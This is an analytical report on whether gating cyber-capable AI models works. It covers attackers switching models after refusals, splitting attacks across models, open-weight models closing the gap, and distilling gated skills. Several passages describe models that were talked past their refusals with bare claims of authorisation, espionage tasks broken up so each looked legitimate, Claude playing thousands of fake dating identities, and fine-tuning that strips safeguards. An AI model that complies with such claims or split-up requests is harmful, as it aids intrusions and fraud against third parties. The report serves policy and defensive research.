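Most of the attackers in the Talos study didn't need to switch models because they got the original one to comply, often with nothing more than an unsupported claim to have permission. In one case, the model objected only after it had built the basic attack tool. Some models did refuse and requested proof of authorisation, particularly when novices made vague requests.

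According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers mostly used closed models. Many kept using them even though the models' developers could in principle monitor the traffic. The small number of recorded switches between models may therefore partly reflect how easily attackers could get past these models' refusals. If refusals become harder to overcome, switching should become more common.

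Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two cases from biology. In one, the developers of a platform for life scientists used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In the other, classifiers confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimated that the researcher got only limited benefit from them.

When Claude refused, the platform's software automatically moved its users to an alternative. The other user stayed with Claude and got less help. People can get around a fallback such as the one from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in the same way, because it limits what they get from one developer but can't stop them from taking the refused request to another.

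Some attackers may never encounter a refusal because they start with a permissive model. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks. The increase could have other causes.

### Several models in one operation

Investigators have documented several operations that used more than one model. In October the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had attacked organisations with AI agents (Geller, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, 2026; Bot Mutiny, *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models*, 2026, summarising a WIRED article).

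Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, published *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) in July and *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) in September. Anthropic's September report describes another case, in which a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks.

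| Operation | Models | Confirmed result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group working in Spanish and English | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 15 organisations compromised | Bot Mutiny |
| Chinese-speaking group | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek | Government targets in Brazil and Colombia compromised | Bot Mutiny |
| Suspected Chinese operators | DeepSeek-v4-pro, run through Claude Code | Government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and two companies in Taiwan compromised | Hunt.io, July |
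| Chinese-speaking operator | Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, interchangeably | A district government in Beijing, an education platform and a university card system compromised | Hunt.io, September |
| French-speaking activist | Claude, with findings from other models | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |

CrowdStrike's researchers provide the most direct field evidence that attackers mix models to get around refusals. They found that groups used several models to take advantage of differences in the models' safeguards. Of the field cases, this is the closest to the laboratory result. Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work on adversaries, told WIRED that protections vary even between models from the same developer.

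Cost is a competing explanation. Meyers also said that legitimate AI users, whose bills are rising, commonly use older models for as much of the work as possible. Geller reports CrowdStrike's view that the main obstacle to a larger campaign is the token budget, not the engineering. Microsoft gives most of MDASH's tasks to a small model to save money.

An attacker avoiding refusals would send the permissive model the most sensitive steps, whereas one saving money would send it the easiest. A list of the models on an attacker's server doesn't show which steps each model handled, so it isn't enough to identify the motive.

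Two of the four groups broke into numerous organisations without elaborate combinations, using simple, publicly available set-ups. None of the four used new exploits, and by Meyers' account they used the speed of AI to reach many systems with ordinary, preventable security problems.

It is unclear whether Hunt.io's July case divided the attack between two models. Claude Code executed the attack and DeepSeek did the reasoning, but users can connect Claude Code to another company's model. Hunt.io calls DeepSeek-v4-pro the "underlying reasoning model" and describes the arrangement as Chinese attack logic running on Anthropic's software, so a Claude model may not have taken part. If none did, the operators had replaced Claude completely while keeping a tool built for it, and Claude's refusals would have had no effect.

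The operator in the September case could change the model behind each agent without changing the agent's task. The models were therefore substitutes for one another, and there is no sign that any of them supplied a skill the others lacked. Hunt.io described the set-up without mentioning refusals as a reason for it. The exploitation still depended on conventional scripts, leaked passwords and published exploit code.

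The same case shows how errors spread when agents share their work. One agent recorded a successful break-in without adequate evidence. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the system kept assigning tasks that assumed the break-in had worked. The three-stage example in the previous section left out such losses.

The French-speaking activist's campaign used stolen access keys and collected political donors' records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The activist used several models for something closer to quality control, with agents vetting findings from different models, a kind of check that MDASH also makes. Comparing models may have saved the activist from chasing false leads, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as a response to refusals.

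A fraud case in the same report has the clearest division of roles among models. A Chinese app studio ran a network of dating apps on which Claude chatted under more than 4,700 invented identities, reaching at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A small model from another company suggested replies for paid human workers, and a third model produced profile pictures.

The fraud wasn't visible in any single conversation. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Spreading work over several companies can therefore hide its purpose, even if nobody planned to hide it. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies involved, which is one of the few ways to see the whole operation.

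An attacker can also divide a task without a second model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that split its work into tasks that each looked legitimate and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them.

More such campaigns have come to light since. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identified one that used DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. Dividing work among models is now well documented, but how much it helps attackers is unknown because these cases have no baselines like those Jones and colleagues ran. The group that compromised 15 organisations with Claude and DeepSeek might have compromised 14, or only two, with DeepSeek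 alone.

### No documented use of a gated specialist

None of these investigations found an attacker combining general models with a gated specialist. In the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. One criminal group tried to access a pre-release Claude model but failed.

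This is encouraging evidence for the gate, but it covers a short period. Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August, and was unavailable for part of June. Anthropic could report only misuse it detected on its own models, so the finding doesn't apply to OpenAI's specialists.

The attackers may also have had little use for a specialist. Anthropic's cases, like CrowdStrike's, mostly involved familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. In the three-stage example, exploit writing would not be a bottleneck for an attacker who could get in with a password.

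General models did help some attackers who wanted new exploits. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking team that used Claude for continuous vulnerability research and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the team confirmed in its own lab. The French-speaking activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in website software with Claude's help, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. These targets may have been much easier than the hardened browsers on which Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differ most. Still, models anyone could buy were already giving attackers part of the skill that the gates are meant to withhold.

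If someone did use a specialist in this way, investigators might not notice. Suppose an approved user asks a specialist to write an exploit for an authorised test, then passes it to someone who runs the rest of an attack with an open-weight model. The specialist's developer would see what looked like permitted work, and the victim would find traces of the exploit but nothing to show which model wrote it. Investigators would need to recover the attacker's files to link the two. The lack of documented cases is therefore fairly weak evidence that such combinations have not happened, and much weaker evidence that they can't.

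### Who gets caught

A developer sees little beyond the use of its own models. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could see only how people used Claude, so when Claude refuses and the user moves to another service, Anthropic can't see what the user does there. Reports from a single developer will therefore tend to miss substitution, unless the user also asked the model to help build the switching system, as the developers of the life-science platform did.

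Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The data can't show whether the other 778 never reached that stage, did it by hand or used another model for it. The 832 accounts also aren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose the ones it knew enough about from a larger number of banned accounts.

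Investigators who recover an attacker's own server see more, because every model and tool is in one place. This is probably why so many of the multi-model cases come from security companies. But they usually find such servers because somebody was careless. All four of CrowdStrike's groups had left theirs open to the internet, and both of Hunt.io's investigations drew on folders the operators had left exposed. In Unit 42's case, the AI agent made the mistake when it set up a file server that shared the operator's entire home directory.

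More careful attackers might be better at combining models, because they have the skill to build a reliable system and check its results. Or they might avoid commercial services and run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them and they don't need to combine models. We can't tell from the exposed servers which is more common.

People who give up after a refusal are missing from both kinds of record, which makes refusals look less effective than they are. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 100 would-be attackers, of whom 80 give up, 15 get the same model to comply and five switch to another model. If investigators publish cases only about the 20 who carried on, a quarter of the cases will involve a switch, although only 5 per cent of the would-be attackers switched. The safeguards will also appear to have failed every time, even though they stopped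 80 of the 100.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, and a security company has little reason to write up an unremarkable failure. The reports are good evidence that attackers switch models and divide work among them, but we can't use them to estimate how often a refusal leads to either.

A better estimate would need records from both the model that refused and the model the attacker switched to. Unit 42 had the operator's files and OpenAI had the refused requests, which is more than most investigations have. If the two companies published the dates of those refusals and of the first DeepSeek attacks, readers could at least see which came first.

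## Open-weight models as replacements for the gated one

An attacker who can do the whole job with one freely available model does not need to combine several or get through a gate. The third premise of the case for splitting is that no such model exists. A gate withholds only what ungated models cannot do. Suppose a gated specialist completes 80 per cent of a set of exploit-writing tasks and the best ungated model completes 30 per cent. The gate then withholds the ability to complete roughly 50 per cent of the tasks. If another company releases an ungated model that completes 75 per cent, that share falls to about 5 per cent, even though the specialist and the checks on its users have not changed.

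The replacement could be a competitor's closed model or an open-weight one. A closed model has safeguards, so it is a full replacement only for people who can get past them. Its developer can also strengthen the safeguards later or withdraw the model, which nobody can do with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

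Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and can remove its refusals with further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

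Sometimes an open-weight model has few safeguards to remove. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK's AISI, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to work step by step toward an exploit. Those tasks had no openly malicious purpose, so the model faced the same difficulty as a classifier that has to tell a maintainer from a thief. A closed model's developer can add account checks to help with that, but the publisher of open weights cannot.

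### How to measure a lag in months

Researchers usually express the distance between open and closed models as a length of time. On a date t, it is:

lag(t) = t − T(s)

Here s is the best score any open-weight model has achieved by date t, and T(s) is the first date on which a closed model scored s or higher.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index, a measure of general ability from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No other open-weight model had beaten that score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available closed models on that date, with a score of 368.

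Open-weight models' lag grows by a day every day until a better one comes out, and then it drops. Measuring the lag on release day therefore gives its lowest value. If a better open-weight model comes out every six months and each is two months behind on release day, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five.

For some earlier models, Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend. The short lag in late 2026 also depends on Chinese developers. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December.

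These figures are all consistent with *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in November that open-weight models lagged by less than a year and that the gap had shortened. That was cautious, since a few weeks earlier the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the average at four months in May 2026.

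Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that were publicly available, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison therefore leaves out a restricted model's score until a public model matches it. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before it released Fable 5. If Mythos Preview had already reached a given score, counting from its announcement would add two months to the lag of any open-weight model that Raschka compares with Fable 5.

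### The lag on cyber tests

A general index covers much more than security, so a model can do well overall but poorly at exploits, as Kimi K3 did. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) therefore measured cyber skill separately, in two ways.

On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to a level requiring more than ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also tested the models on a mock corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

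AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the shorter estimate.

These comparisons all used closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, and at first they didn't. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent.

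Kimi K3 came somewhat closer in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and completed the mock corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The more important difference was in the last stage of an exploit, running code of the attacker's choice, which the leading models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none. In July, no tested open-weight model could replace a gated one for this skill, which is the one the gates mainly protect.

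By the autumn, at least one open-weight model could do much of that work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. This is stronger evidence than a score for reproducing known crashes, because the model produced usable exploits for a browser that millions of people run.

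Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download 148 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, and matched it on AISI's newer and better-defended mock networks. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed roughly the same since July, while openly available models have become more skilled.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Date | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | November 2025 | General | Less than a year |
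| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months, for GLM-5.2 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months, for GLM-5.3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Estimates disagree even on whether open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Epoch's figures suggest they are, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity than in general.

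Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of about four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests are easier to tune a model to, and their questions are more likely to end up in its training data. For example, Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote.

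Turning scores into months also magnifies small errors. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. Measured against these two models, K2.6 was five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro outscored it. With two points fewer, it would have fallen below GPT-5 as well, and the lag would have been eight months. An error of that size is possible, since Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

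CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's ability was unusually uncertain because it rested on a single benchmark, ExploitBench. CAISI combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from which tasks a model solves and how hard they are. On the resulting scale, a model that gains 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent.

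These figures don't show the effect of safeguards, which is the most important difference for an attacker. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets the guarded versions. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations when its classifiers blocked outright, whereas GLM-5.2 worked through its exploit tasks without refusing. For someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, an open-weight model may already be the better tool, even before it catches up in capability.

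### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Marginal risk can change while a gate stays in place, as the dates of two releases show. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), concluded in late September that models with this ability were now openly available. CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so the ability had gone from a gated model to a downloadable one in roughly five months.

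If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, it would have given attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. By October, publishing them would have added only what Mythos Preview could do beyond GLM-5.3. The gate on Mythos Preview had by then lost most of its value, although it had kept attackers from getting the ability sooner.

The effect of releasing GLM-5.3 is harder to judge because it depends on which models count as already available. GLM-5.3 added little if the baseline includes every existing model, since its capabilities were already five months old, but it added a great deal if the baseline includes only models that an unapproved person could use for an attack. The narrower baseline is the right one for assessing misuse, because attackers gain nothing from a model they can't access. Fasano and colleagues likewise conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards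 significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they also expect defenders to benefit.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its judgement of GLM-5.3 calls for some caution. Outside evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable, but offers less support for the claim that it equals Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. That period includes the announcement of Mythos Preview if the lag is counted back from mid-October, when Epoch published the estimate. If the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release instead, the period ends before the announcement, and GLM-5.3 would still have been behind Mythos Preview.

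In April, Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks forecast that similar abilities would appear in open models within weeks. But ten weeks after the announcement, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored well under half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, and a month later Kimi K3 produced no complete exploit on that benchmark. The forecast would have been more accurate for closed models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, and in CAISI's tests it scored 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench and slightly beat Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles. Like other closed models, though, GPT-5.5 came with safeguards.

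A capability can spread without causing the harm people feared. A few weeks before writing *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" with an open-weight Mythos in April, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In the later piece, Lambert still largely stood by the argument, but with less confidence, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive repairs ahead.

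Neither observation is strong evidence. A month is a short time for an attacker to plan and carry out a break-in and for someone to discover it. Successful defence would also increase disclosures, because defenders use the same models to find and report flaws. Lambert's better argument is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use one like Epoch's Firefox exploit, an attacker must still get someone to visit a prepared web page. In terms of the three-stage example, GLM-5.3 may have removed only one of the bottlenecks.

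### Hardware, skill and the supply of new models

Anyone can download the weights of a leading open-weight model, but few people can run one at home. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 3 terabytes, more than 20 Nvidia H200 chips can hold at 141 gigabytes each. CAISI used H200s and newer data-centre chips even for GLM-5.2. Retraining such a model takes even more equipment, as well as expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

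This barrier is lower for someone who only wants to use the model. Hosting companies run open-weight models for paying customers, and developers such as DeepSeek sell access to their own. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at its mock corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A hosting company could monitor its customers much as Anthropic does, which would restore some of the oversight that publishing the weights removed. But a customer turned away by one host can go to another, or rent the chips and run the model directly.

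People with a single gaming computer have to wait longer for a comparable model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. That finding concerns general performance and may not carry over to exploit writing, where long tasks and large models seem to matter more.

Developers can also limit a model's dangerous skills before releasing it, though Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's security data had only a small effect. Even much deeper cuts would protect the public only if every other developer of comparably capable models did the same, because attackers need only one capable, unfiltered model.

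Limiting the supply of new models may be easier than limiting what they contain. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

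In the earlier example, a new open-weight leader appears every six months. Doubling that interval to a year would raise the average lag from five months to eight, and the lag would reach 14 months just before each release. The real effect could be larger, since a company with fewer chips may also be further behind on release day. It could be smaller if other developers released leading models in between, or if Chinese companies made up for lost computing power by training on the outputs of closed models. Such training may already be one reason the lag is so short.

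American open-weight models also limit what the rule can achieve. By Raschka's measure, Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind on 3 December, so removing every Chinese model would have lengthened the general lag only from three months to about six. The rule came too late to affect GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people can keep using and modifying no matter what happens to their developers.

### What the open-weight frameworks propose

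In August 2026, Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in publishing open-weight models more safely. The problems concern the choice of training data, tamper-resistant training, tests of what a modified model can do, staged release, and methods for tracing where copies go. Developers would need solutions to many of these problems today. Casper and colleagues expect even successful tamper-resistant training to make removing safeguards harder but not impossible.

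The November framework by Tse and colleagues comes closer to a set of rules. It treats a capability as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because a closed model's developer can still screen users and block misuse. Developers should also judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training, even if the released version behaves well. The result places the model in one of three zones:

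- Green: the developer publishes the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or to selected users, for instance by giving vetted researchers access while it decides about the weights.
- Red: the developer suspends the release because the model crosses a red line, such as one for cyber offence.

The zone depends partly on how well society can withstand attacks, so a model that is too dangerous to publish now might be acceptable some months later if defenders have made repairs by then.

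Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Security partners first tested it in controlled settings, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and Z.AI published the weights last. Fasano and colleagues describe the same model as released without meaningful safeguards. Both descriptions can be accurate, because staging gives testers and defenders a head start but does not limit use of the weights after publication. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this favourable example describes its own conduct.

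The framework has a more serious weakness, which is that it sets scrutiny by how a model compares with the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive checks for models that exceed that frontier, call for standardised tests for models that match it, and consider lighter measures enough for models well below it. If open-weight models keep lagging by about five months, they could stay below the frontier indefinitely while becoming more dangerous every year. Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind the best closed models when its weights came out, yet it matched the gated Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress calls for a different threshold.

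Developers decide whether to follow any of this. The US government's voluntary review of new models covers some closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the review did not yet cover open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw if they fail a later test.

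## Copying a model's skills by training on its outputs

The fourth premise of the case for splitting is that nobody can copy a gated skill by distillation, which means training another model on the gated model's outputs. Distillation from closed models may partly explain why open-weight models lag so little behind them. An attacker who combines models needs the stronger one during every attack, so its developer can still refuse requests or close the account. If the attacker distils the stronger model instead, they need access only while collecting training data, and then have a copy that the developer can't monitor.

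### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, one model (the teacher) answers a set of inputs, and a developer trains another (the student) to answer similarly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, give the textbook objective. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible over a set of examples:

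L = Σ [(1 − λ) · ℓ_hard(g(x), y) + λ · ℓ_soft(g(x), f(x))]

Here x is an input, y is the known correct answer, f(x) is the teacher's output and g(x) is the student's. The term ℓ_hard measures how far the student's output is from the correct answer, and ℓ_soft measures how far it is from the teacher's. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two terms. When λ is 1, the student learns only from the teacher.

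A language model's output at each step is a probability for every possible next token. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, ℓ_soft is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

The teacher gives token v the probability p(v), and the student gives it q(v). The divergence is zero when these probabilities are the same for every token. Suppose that, for the next token in a comment on some code, the teacher gives "null" a probability of 70 per cent, "zero" 25 per cent and "error" 5 per cent, while the student gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The divergence is about 0.12, and training reduces it by moving all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at once.

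Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, but they can still use it to train a student with cross-entropy. This loss is −ln q(v), where q(v) is the probability the student gives to the token v that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "null", the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the example carries no information about how likely the other two words were. Averaged over many samples from the teacher's probabilities, cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant that the student can't change. Training on text therefore has the same goal as training on probabilities, but it takes many more examples. For instance, the teacher would write "error" in only one sample out of twenty on average.

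The outputs available for training also exclude any text the developer hides. Leading models reason at length before they answer, and a customer may see only a summary of that reasoning. The answer to a hard problem doesn't show which approaches the teacher model tried and abandoned.

### What copies well and what copies badly

A student model most easily picks up skills that are fully visible in the text, such as a standard method for a type of problem or the usual order of steps in a common task. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller system. In one project it describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training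 examples for a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. A set that small probably can't teach a model a new field, but it can change how the model uses its existing knowledge.

A student model has trouble learning what the teacher rarely mentions, because few of the examples contain it. Long tasks are also difficult to copy, because a student trained on the teacher's successful work sees few of the situations that its own mistakes will lead to. Suppose the teacher chooses a workable next action 99 per cent of the time and the student 95 per cent. Over the 32 steps of AISI's mock corporate attack, the teacher would avoid any mistakes 72 per cent of the time and the student 19 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the difference because real agents can often undo a mistake, but a student has trouble learning how to recover from successful examples alone.

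Training on a model's outputs also copies its safeguards poorly. The original model's classifiers stay on its developer's computers, and the new model learns to refuse requests only if its training examples include refusals. Anthropic therefore expects illicitly distilled models to lack most of the original models' protections.

### Learning from the specialist or from the general model

The most direct way to copy a gated skill is to distil the specialist model, which requires approved access to it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. A gate makes such attempts easier to notice because the developer has few customers and knows who they are.

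However, the number of requests might not reveal a distiller. An organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier can have 75 users. If each user's agent made 200 exchanges a day, the organisation would make 450,000 in 30 days, more than in the smallest campaign for which Anthropic published a count in September. An approved customer could therefore collect a substantial training set during what looked like ordinary work. The risk of losing its access and reputation would probably deter it more than any limit on volume.

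Training on the general model's outputs requires no approval. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. It published no figures for this finding, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

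Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that, in a chemistry setting, open models recovered about 40 per cent of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model, and more with stronger teachers. To use invented scores, if the open model started at 20 and the frontier model scored 70, recovering 40 per cent of the gap would bring the open model to 40.

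This kind of indirect learning is harder for a split to prevent than direct copying of the specialist. A developer can keep its specialist away from the public, but it can't sell a useful general model without also selling examples of good reasoning. If stronger teachers also produce stronger students in cybersecurity, every improvement in the public model makes more skill available to copy, even if no one ever gets access to the specialist.

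### Whether the chemistry result carries over to hacking

An agent breaking into a network has to act, read the result and change its plan, sometimes for hours. Small weaknesses in a copied skill have more chances to cause a failure there than in a written answer about chemistry, so a student model may recover a smaller share of the gap on a complete attack than on a set of written answers.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits than at general tasks. That offers some support for this doubt, but only if the model learned largely from Claude, which is disputed.

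Other features of cybersecurity make copying easier. Much of the skill overlaps with ordinary programming, which general models demonstrate in millions of legitimate conversations. A student model that has learned to use tools can also practise on test programs, because software flaws are easy to check, whereas checking an answer about chemistry requires a laboratory. Distillation might therefore need to supply only a starting point, and the student could learn the rest through practice without the teacher model.

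The chemistry figure is a reason to take indirect copying seriously, but it can't be used as an estimate for hacking. A better test would be to train two copies of the same open model, one of them on a general model's outputs with all security content removed, and compare their scores on short exploit tasks and a long mock attack. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### The campaigns that companies have reported

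In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns targeted reasoning or tool use, and Moonshot and MiniMax also targeted coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

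OpenAI and Google also disclosed distillation attacks that month. Google cited one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

In June Anthropic told a US Senate committee about a much larger campaign. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) puts it at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through about 25,000 fake accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven developers and given counts for five of them:

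| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high.

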